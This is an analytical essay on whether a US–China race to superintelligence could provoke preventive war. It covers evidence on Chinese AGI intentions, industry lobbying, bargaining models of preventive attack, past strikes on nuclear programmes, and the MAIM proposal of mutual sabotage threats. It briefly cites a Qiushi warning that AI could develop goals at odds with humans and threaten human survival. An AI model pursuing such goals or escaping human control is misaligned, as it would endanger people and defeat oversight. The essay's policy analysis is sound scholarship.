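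The 20% chance of a Chinese project might depend on what the United States does. If the United States could prove that it had stopped, and this cut the chance to 5%, stopping would be safer. If China instead saw an opening and the chance rose to 40%, the case for building would be stronger. A government close to success has little time to influence its rival, but one deciding years earlier whether to start a crash programme could easily provoke a Chinese programme that would not otherwise exist. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues more generally that a bet can look good in isolation but turn out badly once rivals react. Advocates of racing therefore have to argue that an American project would be the best option even if it provoked a Chinese one.

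A government deciding whether to race would have to make its own estimate of how likely China is to be racing. In 2025 and 2026, participants in the American debate often assumed that China was racing, though the evidence for that was weak.

### What American officials believe

Joe Biden's administration came fairly close to the informed state that Katzke and Futerman describe. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) reports that people around the administration had come to believe that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. The administration began restricting China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released, and slowing China down became the centre of its AI policy.

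Donald Trump's administration talks about a race even more. Trump has declared, in capitals, that whoever wins AI wins. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by stating that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. The interior secretary, Doug Burgum, said that the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race", in a clip played on the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI race*.

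But several of Trump's officials did not expect AGI soon. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea that it was imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". For David Sacks, who served as the White House's AI czar, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", that is, on American chips and software. The winner of a race for customers never reaches a point where it can disarm the loser. In September 2026 Trump adopted "super intelligence" as his name for AI, so his vocabulary is not much of a guide to what he expected either. China's foreign ministry said it "attaches importance" to the change, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

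Chip exports are better evidence than speeches because a government gives something up whether it allows or restricts them. The Trump administration has repeatedly loosened Biden's controls and has let Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States has not consistently behaved as if it were racing. A government that expected the first ASI to neutralise its nuclear weapons would be unlikely to let its rival buy chips that could help build one.

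Sacks supported the sales because he thought it strategically better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have an incentive to make its own. That reasoning makes sense if the contest will last for decades, but much less if ASI could arrive within a few years and settle it. Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the shift partly to the commercial interests of American technology firms that could no longer profit from the controls and wanted foreign markets.

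### What China appears to be doing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge, is the best-known critic of the idea that China is racing. His book chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026), quoted by Rendall and colleagues, concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, had already made the case in The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025). They found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project, and argue that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is close and that its leaders mainly want AI to move the economy beyond low-cost exports.

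*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, covers the American side. The Transformer article draws on that paper and adds evidence about China. The AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive outline of Chinese AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which spread through whole economies and gave no country a decisive advantage. Most tellingly, the government has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, as a serious state project to build AGI would require.

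Funding levels support the same conclusion. Zhipu, one of the Chinese companies that openly pursue AGI, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. China also gives away many of its best models. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping again promoted open-source AI as a public good, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. A state that wanted sole possession of a decisive weapon would probably not encourage open releases, although companies may have kept better models private.

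Xi does treat AI as important. *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era* (Ma, 2026) reported that his appearance at the conference signalled that China was raising AI from a technology priority to a pillar of its geopolitical strategy. According to *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (Xinhua, 2026), the questions in his speech included how people can get along with thinking machines and how to keep the world safe when algorithms take part in decisions. These are concerns about control and fairness, and he could have them without believing that the first superintelligence would rule the world.

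### Signs that China wants AGI too

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET) agrees that China is ahead of the United States in spreading AI through society, but it denies that China has turned away from AGI. It argues that the Chinese state supports several routes to AGI at once, including large language models, brain-inspired AI, and "embodied" AI that learns by acting in the physical world through robots. Many top Chinese scientists consider embodied AI the most promising route. If they are right, the factory robots that Western analysts count as practical applications are also part of AGI research.

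In March 2026, China's government promised in its 15th Five-Year Plan to "explore" ways of developing AGI, though the plan's executive summary does not mention AGI. Transformer regards the wording as cautious, and the Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI. Qian argues in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that the term can no longer be read that way, because the planners list general-purpose models separately. She still describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested but not convinced that AGI will transform everything.

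Qian's more troubling evidence is work that Chinese laboratories do not label as AGI. A state-backed institute in Shanghai reported in September 2025 that its system had found over 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026, the company MiniMax said that AI was writing 80% of its new code. American laboratories expect this kind of automation to lead to an intelligence explosion. Chinese companies automate their coding because it is useful, whatever they believe about AGI, so an analyst who searches their statements for American terms will miss this work.

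By November 2026, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, had published an article warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an intelligence explosion and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on that danger in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The article did not call for a slowdown, and it may express the journal's view rather than a change of policy.

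The *Qiushi* article shows that people close to the leadership have considered superintelligence, but it supports only part of the awareness assumption. A government that believes ASI could kill everyone has a reason for restraint, while one that believes ASI would let its owner disarm every rival has a reason to race or to attack a rival's project. There is much less public evidence that Chinese leaders hold the second belief.

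On balance, the record through late 2026 supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's narrower claim that China is not running a crash programme to reach superintelligence first, but not the stronger claim that China has no interest in AGI. His article with Loke predates both the Five-Year Plan and the *Qiushi* warning. Even without a crash programme, China might not agree to slow down. In *America and China are stuck in different AI races* (2026), John Rapley compares the American effort to a sprint and the Chinese one to a marathon, and he thinks Beijing has no intention of slowing its progress to ease American fears. China could also be running a secret project, though Katzke and Futerman think it would be hard to hide the necessary energy, supply chains and researchers.

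### Companies, lobbying and leaders

The United States does not behave on AI like a single actor with one set of goals, as realist models assume countries do. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write in The Wire China that the race to AGI is between American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify it. A company might keep racing for investors and customers even if its government saw no threat from China.

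Companies also shape what the government believes. According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. When California considered a bill in 2024 that would have required safety tests for powerful models, a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In its comments on Trump's Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support all its proposals, including looser copyright rules.

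Anthropic lobbies for tighter chip controls, which would hold back its Chinese competitors, while Nvidia lobbies for looser ones, which would let it sell more chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in November 2025 that China was "going to win the AI race" and partly blamed export restrictions. He soon revised this to say that China was "nanoseconds behind America" (Nolan, 2025, *Is China about to win the AI race*). American chip policy may therefore reflect who influences the president more than any calculation of national survival.

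A claim can be true even if the people making it stand to benefit, and Transformer accepts that some advocates sincerely fear China. Transformer also has some ties to the debate. Hashim, a co-author of the research, edits the publication, and its main funder, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded some of the groups that influenced Biden's policy. The article discloses the funding. Rendall and colleagues think the warnings about China resemble earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat.

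Leaders can also draw opposite conclusions from the same event. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day of Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Sacks took it as proof that the race was close and that Trump was right to scrap Biden's executive order on AI, which he said had held American companies back. An official who feared sudden AGI could as easily have concluded that the chip controls needed tightening. The difference depends on what officials already believed, so a theory that predicts policy from a country's position in the world cannot explain it.

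China is not a single actor either. Qian describes Chinese scientists who want to build AGI and present their research as a contribution to the government's economic plans. Some of their ideas have reached China's leaders. In April 2025, Zheng Nanning, a professor who sees AGI as machines that can act in and adapt to the physical and social world, briefed a Politburo study session that Xi chaired. American statements can strengthen one side in debates within China. At a Shanghai meeting in summer 2025, a Chinese participant said the opening line of the American Action Plan had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

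## Why a state might attack a rival's AI project

A government that expected a rival to gain permanent dominance through AI might attack before that happened. Strategists call this a preventive attack, meaning one made to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. An attack is pre-emptive if the attacker thinks the enemy is already about to strike. The political scientist Jack Levy traces the preventive motive to leaders' fear that their country is declining. He expects the motive to depend on how fast the country is declining, how far behind it will fall, how likely a later war is, and whether the country could win now with acceptable losses.

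### The commitment problem

War is so expensive that it is puzzling why rational governments ever fight. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100, the stronger has an 80% chance of winning a war, and the war would cost each of them 10. If they fight, the stronger can expect to end up with 70 and the weaker with 10. Any peaceful split that gave the stronger between 70 and 90 would leave both better off than fighting.

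James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why states might fight rather than make a deal. First, to get better terms, they may hide their real strength or determination, which makes a fair deal hard to find. Second, they may find one but have no way to make it last, which is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can promise to keep to today's terms, but it will later be able to demand better ones, and there is no world government to stop it. The declining state may prefer to fight while it still has a reasonable chance of winning, even if both sides know all the facts and the rising state sincerely wants peace today.

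In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Robert Powell (2006) found the same mechanism in pre-emptive attacks and in disputes over sources of power, such as Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938. Bargains over AI are similar, because a state that let its rival have more computing power would be weaker in the next negotiation. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to ASI and concludes that commitment problems create a significant risk of war before any state has built it.

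### The condition for preventive war

A simplified version of these models shows when a declining state (D) would attack a rising one (R). The two divide something worth 1 in every period, where a period is roughly the time they need to strike a new bargain. Each period counts δ times as much as the one before, with δ between 0 and 1, so all periods together are worth 1/(1−δ). If they fight, the winner keeps everything permanently. R's chance of winning is p₁ now and p₂ from the next period on. War reduces D's payoff by c_D and R's by c_R, measured in units of one period's stakes.

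1. If D fights now, it expects (1−p₁)/(1−δ) − c_D.
2. If D waits, the most it can get in this period is everything, which is worth 1.
3. In the next period R could fight and expect p₂/(1−δ) − c_R, so it will not settle for less. That leaves D at most (1−p₂)/(1−δ) + c_R, which is worth δ times as much today.
4. D therefore attacks if (1−p₁)/(1−δ) − c_D > 1 + δ[(1−p₂)/(1−δ) + c_R].
5. Multiplying both sides by 1−δ and cancelling terms gives **δp₂ − p₁ > (1−δ)(c_D + δc_R)**.

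The left side measures the coming shift in power, and the right side measures the losses from war. When the left side is larger, R could hand over everything it has today and still not make up for what D will lose later.

With δ = 0.9, the whole future is worth 10. If ASI would raise R's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.95, the left side is 0.9 × 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.355. D attacks if war costs each state 1, because the right side is then only 0.19, but not if war costs each state 5, which raises the right side to 0.95.

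The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If the same shift came in nine equal steps, R's chance of winning would rise from 0.5 to only 0.55 in the first step. The left side would be slightly negative at that step (0.9 × 0.55 − 0.5 = −0.005) and would stay negative at every later one. D would never attack, even if war cost nothing, because R could compensate D along the way. In this model, only a sudden jump causes preventive war, and the racing argument predicts such a jump.

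A threatened state can also make itself harder to dominate. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. If such measures reduced p₂ from 0.95 to 0.7, the left side would fall to 0.13. Peace would then be the better choice even if each state lost only 1 by going to war.

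### What nuclear weapons change

The left side of the condition cannot exceed 1, so with δ = 0.9, a war that cost each state about 5.3 or more would never be worth fighting, however large the shift in power. A nuclear exchange could easily cost that much. This helps explain why the United States and the Soviet Union, once both had nuclear weapons, never fought a major war against each other despite large changes in their relative power.

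ASI could weaken this protection because c_D and c_R come from different wars. c_D is what D would lose by attacking now, while both states' nuclear weapons still work as they do today. c_R is what R would lose in a later war, after it had ASI. If ASI gave R a decisive military advantage, c_R would fall to almost nothing, because D could no longer retaliate.

| Situation (δ = 0.9, p₁ = 0.5, p₂ = 0.95) | c_D | c_R | Left side | Right side | Result |
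|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War is fairly cheap for both | 1 | 1 | 0.355 | 0.19 | War |
| War is very costly for both | 5 | 5 | 0.355 | 0.95 | Peace |
| ASI will protect R from retaliation | 5 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.50 | Peace |
| The same, but D can attack on a small scale | 2 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.20 | War |

Once c_R is zero, D attacks if it can do so for less than 3.55. The limited attack that Katzke and Futerman describe might fall below that threshold. They think it could even involve small nuclear weapons. China's official promise never to use nuclear weapons first would not rule out a cyberattack or a conventional strike.

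D would then have to estimate the risk of escalation. Suppose a limited attack would do D 1 unit of harm and a nuclear war would do another 50, five times the value of the whole future at stake. D would attack only if it put the chance of nuclear war below about 5%. But Katzke and Futerman assume that a state fears total subjection as much as destruction. If D therefore put the harm from nuclear war at only 10, the value of the whole future, it would accept a chance of up to about 25%.

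The model probably overstates the temptation to attack in one respect, because it assumes that fighting settles the matter permanently. A raid that destroyed some data centres might only delay the rival's project.

### Three ways to race without provoking an attack

Katzke and Futerman argue that the United States could build ASI without a serious risk of great-power war only if its nuclear-armed rivals did not grasp what ASI could do, if it could deceive them about its progress, or if they thought their own chances of winning the race were good enough that attacking was not worth the risk.

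They find a problem with each. If China has not grasped the importance of ASI, it is not racing, so the United States does not need to race against it. Deception would be hard because a project of that size is difficult to hide. If China thought it could win, the race would have to be very close, and the United States would not have the lead that Aschenbrenner wants it to use for safety.

The argument about an unaware China is effective against people who want to race for protection, but it does not show that such a race would be dangerous right away. As of late 2026 there was little public evidence that Chinese leaders expected the first ASI to bring dominance, so an American project might attract no attack until they changed their minds, perhaps when it was nearly finished. The list also leaves out a rival that understands the danger but decides that an attack would fail or have unacceptable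 consequences. Katzke and Futerman reply that the consequences of a limited attack might seem acceptable.

They also describe a dilemma about espionage. If rivals can steal the project's secrets, they can keep pace and the United States gains no lasting lead, but if they can't, they may attack the project. Even the Manhattan Project leaked important information to the Soviet Union. The surveillance and isolation that come with strict security may also put off talented researchers, and moving the work to a few guarded sites makes it easier to destroy in a single attack.

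Spying that only partly succeeded could be worse than either of these cases. Spies might learn enough to frighten their government but not enough to help it catch up, or they might steal a model that their country lacked the chips to run at scale. Their government would then know it was losing and have a reason to strike. But good spying could also calm a government by showing it that the other side's project was failing.

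### When an attack is most likely

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND ask whether competition over AGI makes war more likely. The paper's four variables, as quoted by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) in his newsletter, *Import AI*, are the expected shift in the balance of power, how well preventive action would work, what the state taking it would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. Another version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, has the same main findings.

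The shift in power that leaders expect depends on what they believe about AGI. Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's lead to last. A government that expected AGI to spread gradually, as electricity did, would have little reason to attack.

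Bombing a data centre destroys chips, but the researchers keep their knowledge and the developer may have copies of the model elsewhere. The harm to the attacker depends mainly on how the victim would retaliate, and both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. But if leaders believe war with the rival will come sooner or later, they will expect waiting to delay that harm, not prevent it, and to leave them facing a stronger rival.

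Burdette and Demelash analyse three scenarios and find that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. This is the opposite of the usual picture, in which a desperate China attacks the United States.

The condition for preventive war may explain this, with the leader now as the declining state. Suppose the follower's chance of winning a war would rise from 0.05 to 0.5 if it caught up. The left side is then 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.40, a little more than before, while the leader's superior forces greatly reduce the cost of an early war. If an early war would cost the leader 0.5 and a later war would cost the follower 1, the right side is only 0.14, so the leader attacks. But if catching up restored nuclear deterrence, so that a later war would cost the follower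 5, the right side would be 0.50 and the leader would keep the peace, because it could tolerate an equal that was deterred from attacking it.

The United States faced a choice like this between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had the atomic bomb. Some Americans called for a preventive war before the Soviet Union could build its own bomb. The government never launched one, and NSC 68, a major policy paper of 1950, rejected the idea. Jacob Stokes of CNAS thinks that if China made a surprise breakthrough in AI, the United States should consider extreme actions such as striking the data centres behind a Chinese AGI, possibly before it was complete.

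Clark argues that the leaders most likely to attack are those who believe AI may become very powerful. Advisers may therefore make an attack more likely by telling leaders how powerful AI could be, even though telling them seems obviously right. Exercises with human players lend Clark's view some support. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players who thought AGI would favour whoever had it first wanted a more aggressive American response.

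### Strikes on nuclear programmes

Governments have faced a similar decision about rivals that were building nuclear weapons. Sometimes they attacked and sometimes they held back.

| Year | Possible attacker | Target | Was the target nuclear-armed? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963–64 | United States | China | Not yet | Considered an attack and rejected it; China tested a bomb in October 1964 |
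| 1969 | Soviet Union | China | Yes, with a small arsenal | Sounded out American officials about an attack but did not carry it out |
| 1981 | Israel | Iraq | No | Bombed the Osirak reactor |
| 1994 | United States | North Korea | Possibly had plutonium for a bomb or two | Planned a strike but negotiated a freeze instead |
| 2007 | Israel | Syria | No | Bombed a reactor in the eastern desert |
| 2025 | Israel and the United States | Iran | No | Bombed several nuclear sites |

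The countries that were attacked had no nuclear weapons and were much weaker than their attackers. The Soviet case is the closest to a clash between the United States and China, because China already had the bomb. The Soviet Union held back even though Soviet and Chinese troops had recently killed one another on the border. China's small arsenal may have been enough to make the risk unacceptable. North Korea's main protection was conventional artillery within range of Seoul.

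Attacks on nuclear programmes succeeded most easily when the programme depended on one building. Israel destroyed the Syrian reactor in a single raid, and Syria did not retaliate. But destroying a building did not always end a programme. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that the Osirak raid forced Iraq onto a slower route to the bomb but also led Saddam Hussein to start a secret weapons programme, which Iraq had not had before. The 2025 attacks on Iran did not settle the dispute either, and by March 2026 the United States was at war with Iran again.

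An attacker can also misjudge its target. Preventive attack was widely debated in Washington after the attacks of 11 September 2001 (RAND, 2006). In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly to stop a nuclear programme, but its inspectors found that Iraq had no active one. Judging how close a rival's AI was to superintelligence would probably be harder than looking for the centrifuges used to enrich uranium.

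These cases are an imperfect guide to ASI. A country that failed to stop a rival from building a bomb could still deter it with its own weapons, as the United States did with the Soviet Union. If the racing argument's assumptions hold, failing to stop a rival's ASI might leave a country unable to deter anyone. That risk would give it a stronger motive to attack than any government in the table had, but the target would also be much more dangerous.

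There is some evidence that a limited attack on a nuclear power can stay limited. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones hit Russian nuclear-capable bombers at several air bases, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But the two countries had been at war for years, so the raid was a poor test of what would happen if one nuclear power attacked another in peacetime.

### Reasons to doubt that a state would attack

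An AI project is harder to destroy than a reactor because its chips, laboratories and power supplies can be spread across a continent. Mazarr (2026) writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This is one of his objections to using the threat of sabotage as a standing deterrent.

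An attacker might not need to hit all of a rival's data centres, particularly if the project had moved its work to a few guarded sites. Individual data centres are vulnerable, as Iran showed in March 2026 when it bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. But those countries are close to Iran and have no nuclear weapons, so the attack is weak evidence about whether China would bomb data centres in Virginia.

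Mazarr also points out that there is no obvious threshold for an attack. A nuclear programme has recognisable milestones, such as producing enough uranium for a bomb or carrying out a test. AI systems usually improve from one model to the next, and no single model marks the point when a rival must act. A cautious government could keep waiting for the next model until it was too late. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's leading systems were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion. That could serve as a threshold, but outsiders would have to recognise it in time, and most of the evidence would be inside the laboratory.

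The strongest reason to expect restraint is that both countries have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over research that looks harmless. They add that either country might still risk nuclear war to avoid falling permanently behind, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. But John F. Kennedy had photographs of Soviet missiles, and still chose a naval blockade over the air strikes that some of his advisers wanted. A president with only an intelligence report about a training run would find it harder to justify even a blockade.

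Many leaders may not believe in superintelligence. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, predicts that China will follow American projects closely and that American security probably could not prevent it. But it says influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. Their disbelief makes an attack less likely for now. If a dramatic demonstration changed their minds, they might have to decide whether to attack within a few weeks, without the years of debate that American officials had about the Soviet bomb.

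### Taiwan

Most of the world's most advanced chips, including Nvidia's AI chips, come from factories in Taiwan. China claims the island as its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would add to tensions and make a crisis there more likely to turn into war.

Several of the doubts about preventive attack also do not apply to Taiwan. Its chip factories are few, fragile and close to China, and it has no nuclear weapons. China could blockade the island and cut off much of the supply of chips to American companies without firing at American territory, and Chinese leaders could present the operation as an internal matter. China would lose less than it once would have, because American export controls already keep it from getting the best Taiwanese chips. But the United States might fight to defend Taiwan, so the operation could still lead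 to a war between nuclear powers.

A Chinese blockade of Taiwan would be a slow way to stop an American ASI project. American companies would keep the chips they had already installed, and new factories in the United States would supply some more. If the project were a few months from success, China would risk a war without stopping the project. A government that wanted to use Taiwan to win the race would therefore have to act years before ASI arrived, when it would be least certain that ASI was coming. AI is more likely to be an additional reason for a war over Taiwan than the only one.

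### Could the leading state promise restraint?

If rivals would attack because they fear what the United States might do with ASI, the United States could try to reassure them. Liam Patell and Oliver Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how it could show that it would not use AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it gained the power to do so. They argue that this would serve the United States' own interests, because a preventive war would do it great harm even if it won. They also note that during the Cold War it sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than victory.

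A promise alone would achieve little, because an aggressive government would make the same promise to buy time. Patell and Guest ask which sacrifices could make such a promise believable. In their model, spending money today to show goodwill does not work, because an aggressive state gains even more than a peaceful one from calming its rivals and so would spend the money too.

A penalty can deter a state from breaking a promise not to dominate its rival only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from domination. Loss of reputation would probably be too small. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries could do little to punish a state they could no longer resist.

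A peaceful leadership can also turn aggressive, because someone else takes office or because power changes what leaders want. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival loses c if it starts a preventive war and V if it waits and the other state dominates it. If p is the chance that a peaceful leadership turns aggressive, the expected loss from waiting is pV, and the rival attacks if that is greater than c. If domination would be five times as bad as the war, the rival would attack if it thought the chance of this change was above 20%.

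Some of Patell and Guest's proposals are ordinary political measures. Congress could take more control over first strikes and covert operations, and developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. Other proposals are much more radical. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a foreign country and use them remotely, agreeing that the host could destroy them if the United States broke its word. It could also build weapons that physically cannot fire first, or arrange for some of its military systems to shut down if it launched a first strike. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such arrangements today.

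Even these could fail if the military advantage were decisive. Patell and Guest acknowledge that an aggressive state might seize the chips held abroad or train a new AI without the old restrictions. The chips might also be worth little to a country that ASI had made vastly richer. A penalty binds the leading state only if someone else can still impose it, which would mean the leading state is not all-powerful. The surest solution is for the United States to prove that it has made domination impossible, for example by building AI that lacks the necessary abilities. But then it would be giving up the advantage rather than promising to use it kindly, and rivals would need a way to check. Aschenbrenner's plan to offer China non-interference after winning would preserve the advantage, but by then the United States could break its word at no risk.

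Restraint is more promising when rivals are unsure what will happen. Suppose Chinese leaders saw a 50% chance that ASI could bring dominance, a 50% chance that the United States would build it first, and a 30% chance that the United States would then use it to destroy the Chinese state. The combined risk of destruction would be 7.5%, well below the 20% threshold in the earlier example, and a modest American promise could lower it further. If Chinese leaders became certain that the United States was about to gain dominance, the risk would rise to 30%. American assurances would then have to cut it by a third to prevent an attack, when Chinese leaders had most reason to doubt them.

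## Whether threats of sabotage could keep the peace

Threats might still deter a government that does not trust its rival's promises. In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed that great powers could prevent a race to ASI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state would have little reason to seek dominance through AI because it would expect its rivals to wreck the project before it succeeded.

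Hendrycks and his co-authors expect frightened states to threaten sabotage whether or not anyone plans for it. They recommend that governments organise those threats to make them less likely to lead to war.

### How the threats would work

The main case is the United States and China threatening each other, but IAPS notes that Russia might have more reason than China to use sabotage because it cannot compete in AI. A threatened state would have a reason to act whether its rival dominated it with an ASI or lost control of one, so it would not need to know which was more likely.

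The threats form an escalation ladder, which runs from mild measures to severe ones:

1. Spies find out how far the rival's project has got.
2. Agents or hackers secretly spoil its training runs.
3. Open cyberattacks disable its data centres.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy the data centres or their power supply.
5. The attacks spread to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

David Abecassis explains in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the ladder gives the target a chance to back down at each step and lets the attacker find out whether mild measures are enough. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the paper, favours an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

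*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) gives several reasons to take threats of sabotage seriously. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and produce so much heat that a state could not easily put them underground. Most laboratories have poor security, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. Intelligence agencies don't need a new policy to begin, since spying on rivals and preparing cyberattacks are already their job.

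Under the proposal, governments would make the threats safer by telling each other which projects they consider intolerable, building data centres far from cities and military bases, accepting inspections, and not fortifying their AI projects. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an opinion piece in TIME by supporters of MAIM, adds that the United States must make its own threat clear to rivals.

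### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The arrangement is named after mutual assured destruction (MAD) but works quite differently. Under MAD, neither Cold War superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a state watches for | Missile launches, which satellites and radar can detect | Progress inside a rival's laboratories, which it learns about mainly from spies |
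| What would make it act | A nuclear attack | A project that seems to be nearing superintelligence |
| What it threatens | Destruction of the attacker's cities | At first, damage to the AI project |
| When it acts | After the enemy has attacked | Before the rival has finished |
| Whether its action would work | Almost certainly | Unclear |
| Whether someone must know who attacked | Yes, or the victim cannot retaliate | No, because fear of anonymous sabotage can also deter |

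*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, made a similar comparison in April 2025. It lists seven features that make MAD effective, including clear red lines, visible attacks and near-certain retaliation, and argues that MAIM lacks or may lack them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong standard because MAIM does not depend on retaliation. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They also want MAIM to last only some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

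Their reply deals with the objection about attribution, but acting first creates a problem that MAD largely avoids. A state with a secure second-strike capability can wait to see whether an alarm is false, because it could still retaliate if the attack were real. Under MAIM, a state that waits too long may lose its chance to act, so it has to decide while it is still unsure. Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD. MAD kept the peace because neither side could gain from striking first, while MAIM makes striking first official policy. Iran is also an awkward model because it had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

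### Seeing a rival's progress

MAIM requires each state to know roughly how close its rival is to superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that this is harder to judge than the proposal assumes. A satellite can photograph a data centre but cannot show what its chips are computing. According to MIRI, even developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and a finished model can improve a lot with extra training or better tools. A foreign spy would usually know less than the developers do.

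Even good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that a rival is close to ASI. Spies report that it is close 90% of the time when this is true and 10% of the time when it is not. The chance of a correct alarm in any year is then 4.5% (0.05 × 0.9) and the chance of a false one is 9.5% (0.95 × 0.1), so about two alarms in three would be false.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they say this is true of any race to ASI. They think MAIM would help because the threat of sabotage could persuade states to accept inspections. Abecassis considers this circular, because the threat is supposed to secure inspections, but a state needs inspections to know when to carry it out. The state could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to dangerous AI, but that would be a kind of blackmail, and he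 knows of no precedent.

Spying can provide enough information to justify mild measures, but it would rarely provide enough to justify missiles. A defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article conceded that it is less stable than MAD because visibility is limited and it is uncertain whether sabotage would work.

### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks suggests drawing the red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems design the next generation of AI without human help. This is the activity most likely to cause an intelligence explosion. But a laboratory could approach it gradually, with AI doing a little more of the research each year. AI already writes most of MiniMax's new code. Few people would think that justifies bombing a data centre, and it is unclear what further step would justify an attack.

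MIRI adds that this red line comes very late. If a recursion produced ASI within days or weeks, rivals might not be able to respond in time. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections this would take months or years. They also argue that a vague line can deter. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid.

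A state can easily avoid crossing that line, because work on ordinary products doesn't disable power grids. But AI companies could cross Hendrycks's line through work that looks harmless, because a model trained to be better at programming will probably be better at AI research too, even if its developer didn't intend that.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Rivals could see these more easily and would have more time to react. But states would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI, which Hendrycks and his co-authors hope to keep.

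### Sabotage that only delays

A developer whose training run is sabotaged can resume from a saved copy. Destroying the hardware is hard because AI chips are of several kinds and belong to different organisations, and their operators could switch off the power once they noticed an attack. The Stuxnet cyberattack probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached, according to MIRI.

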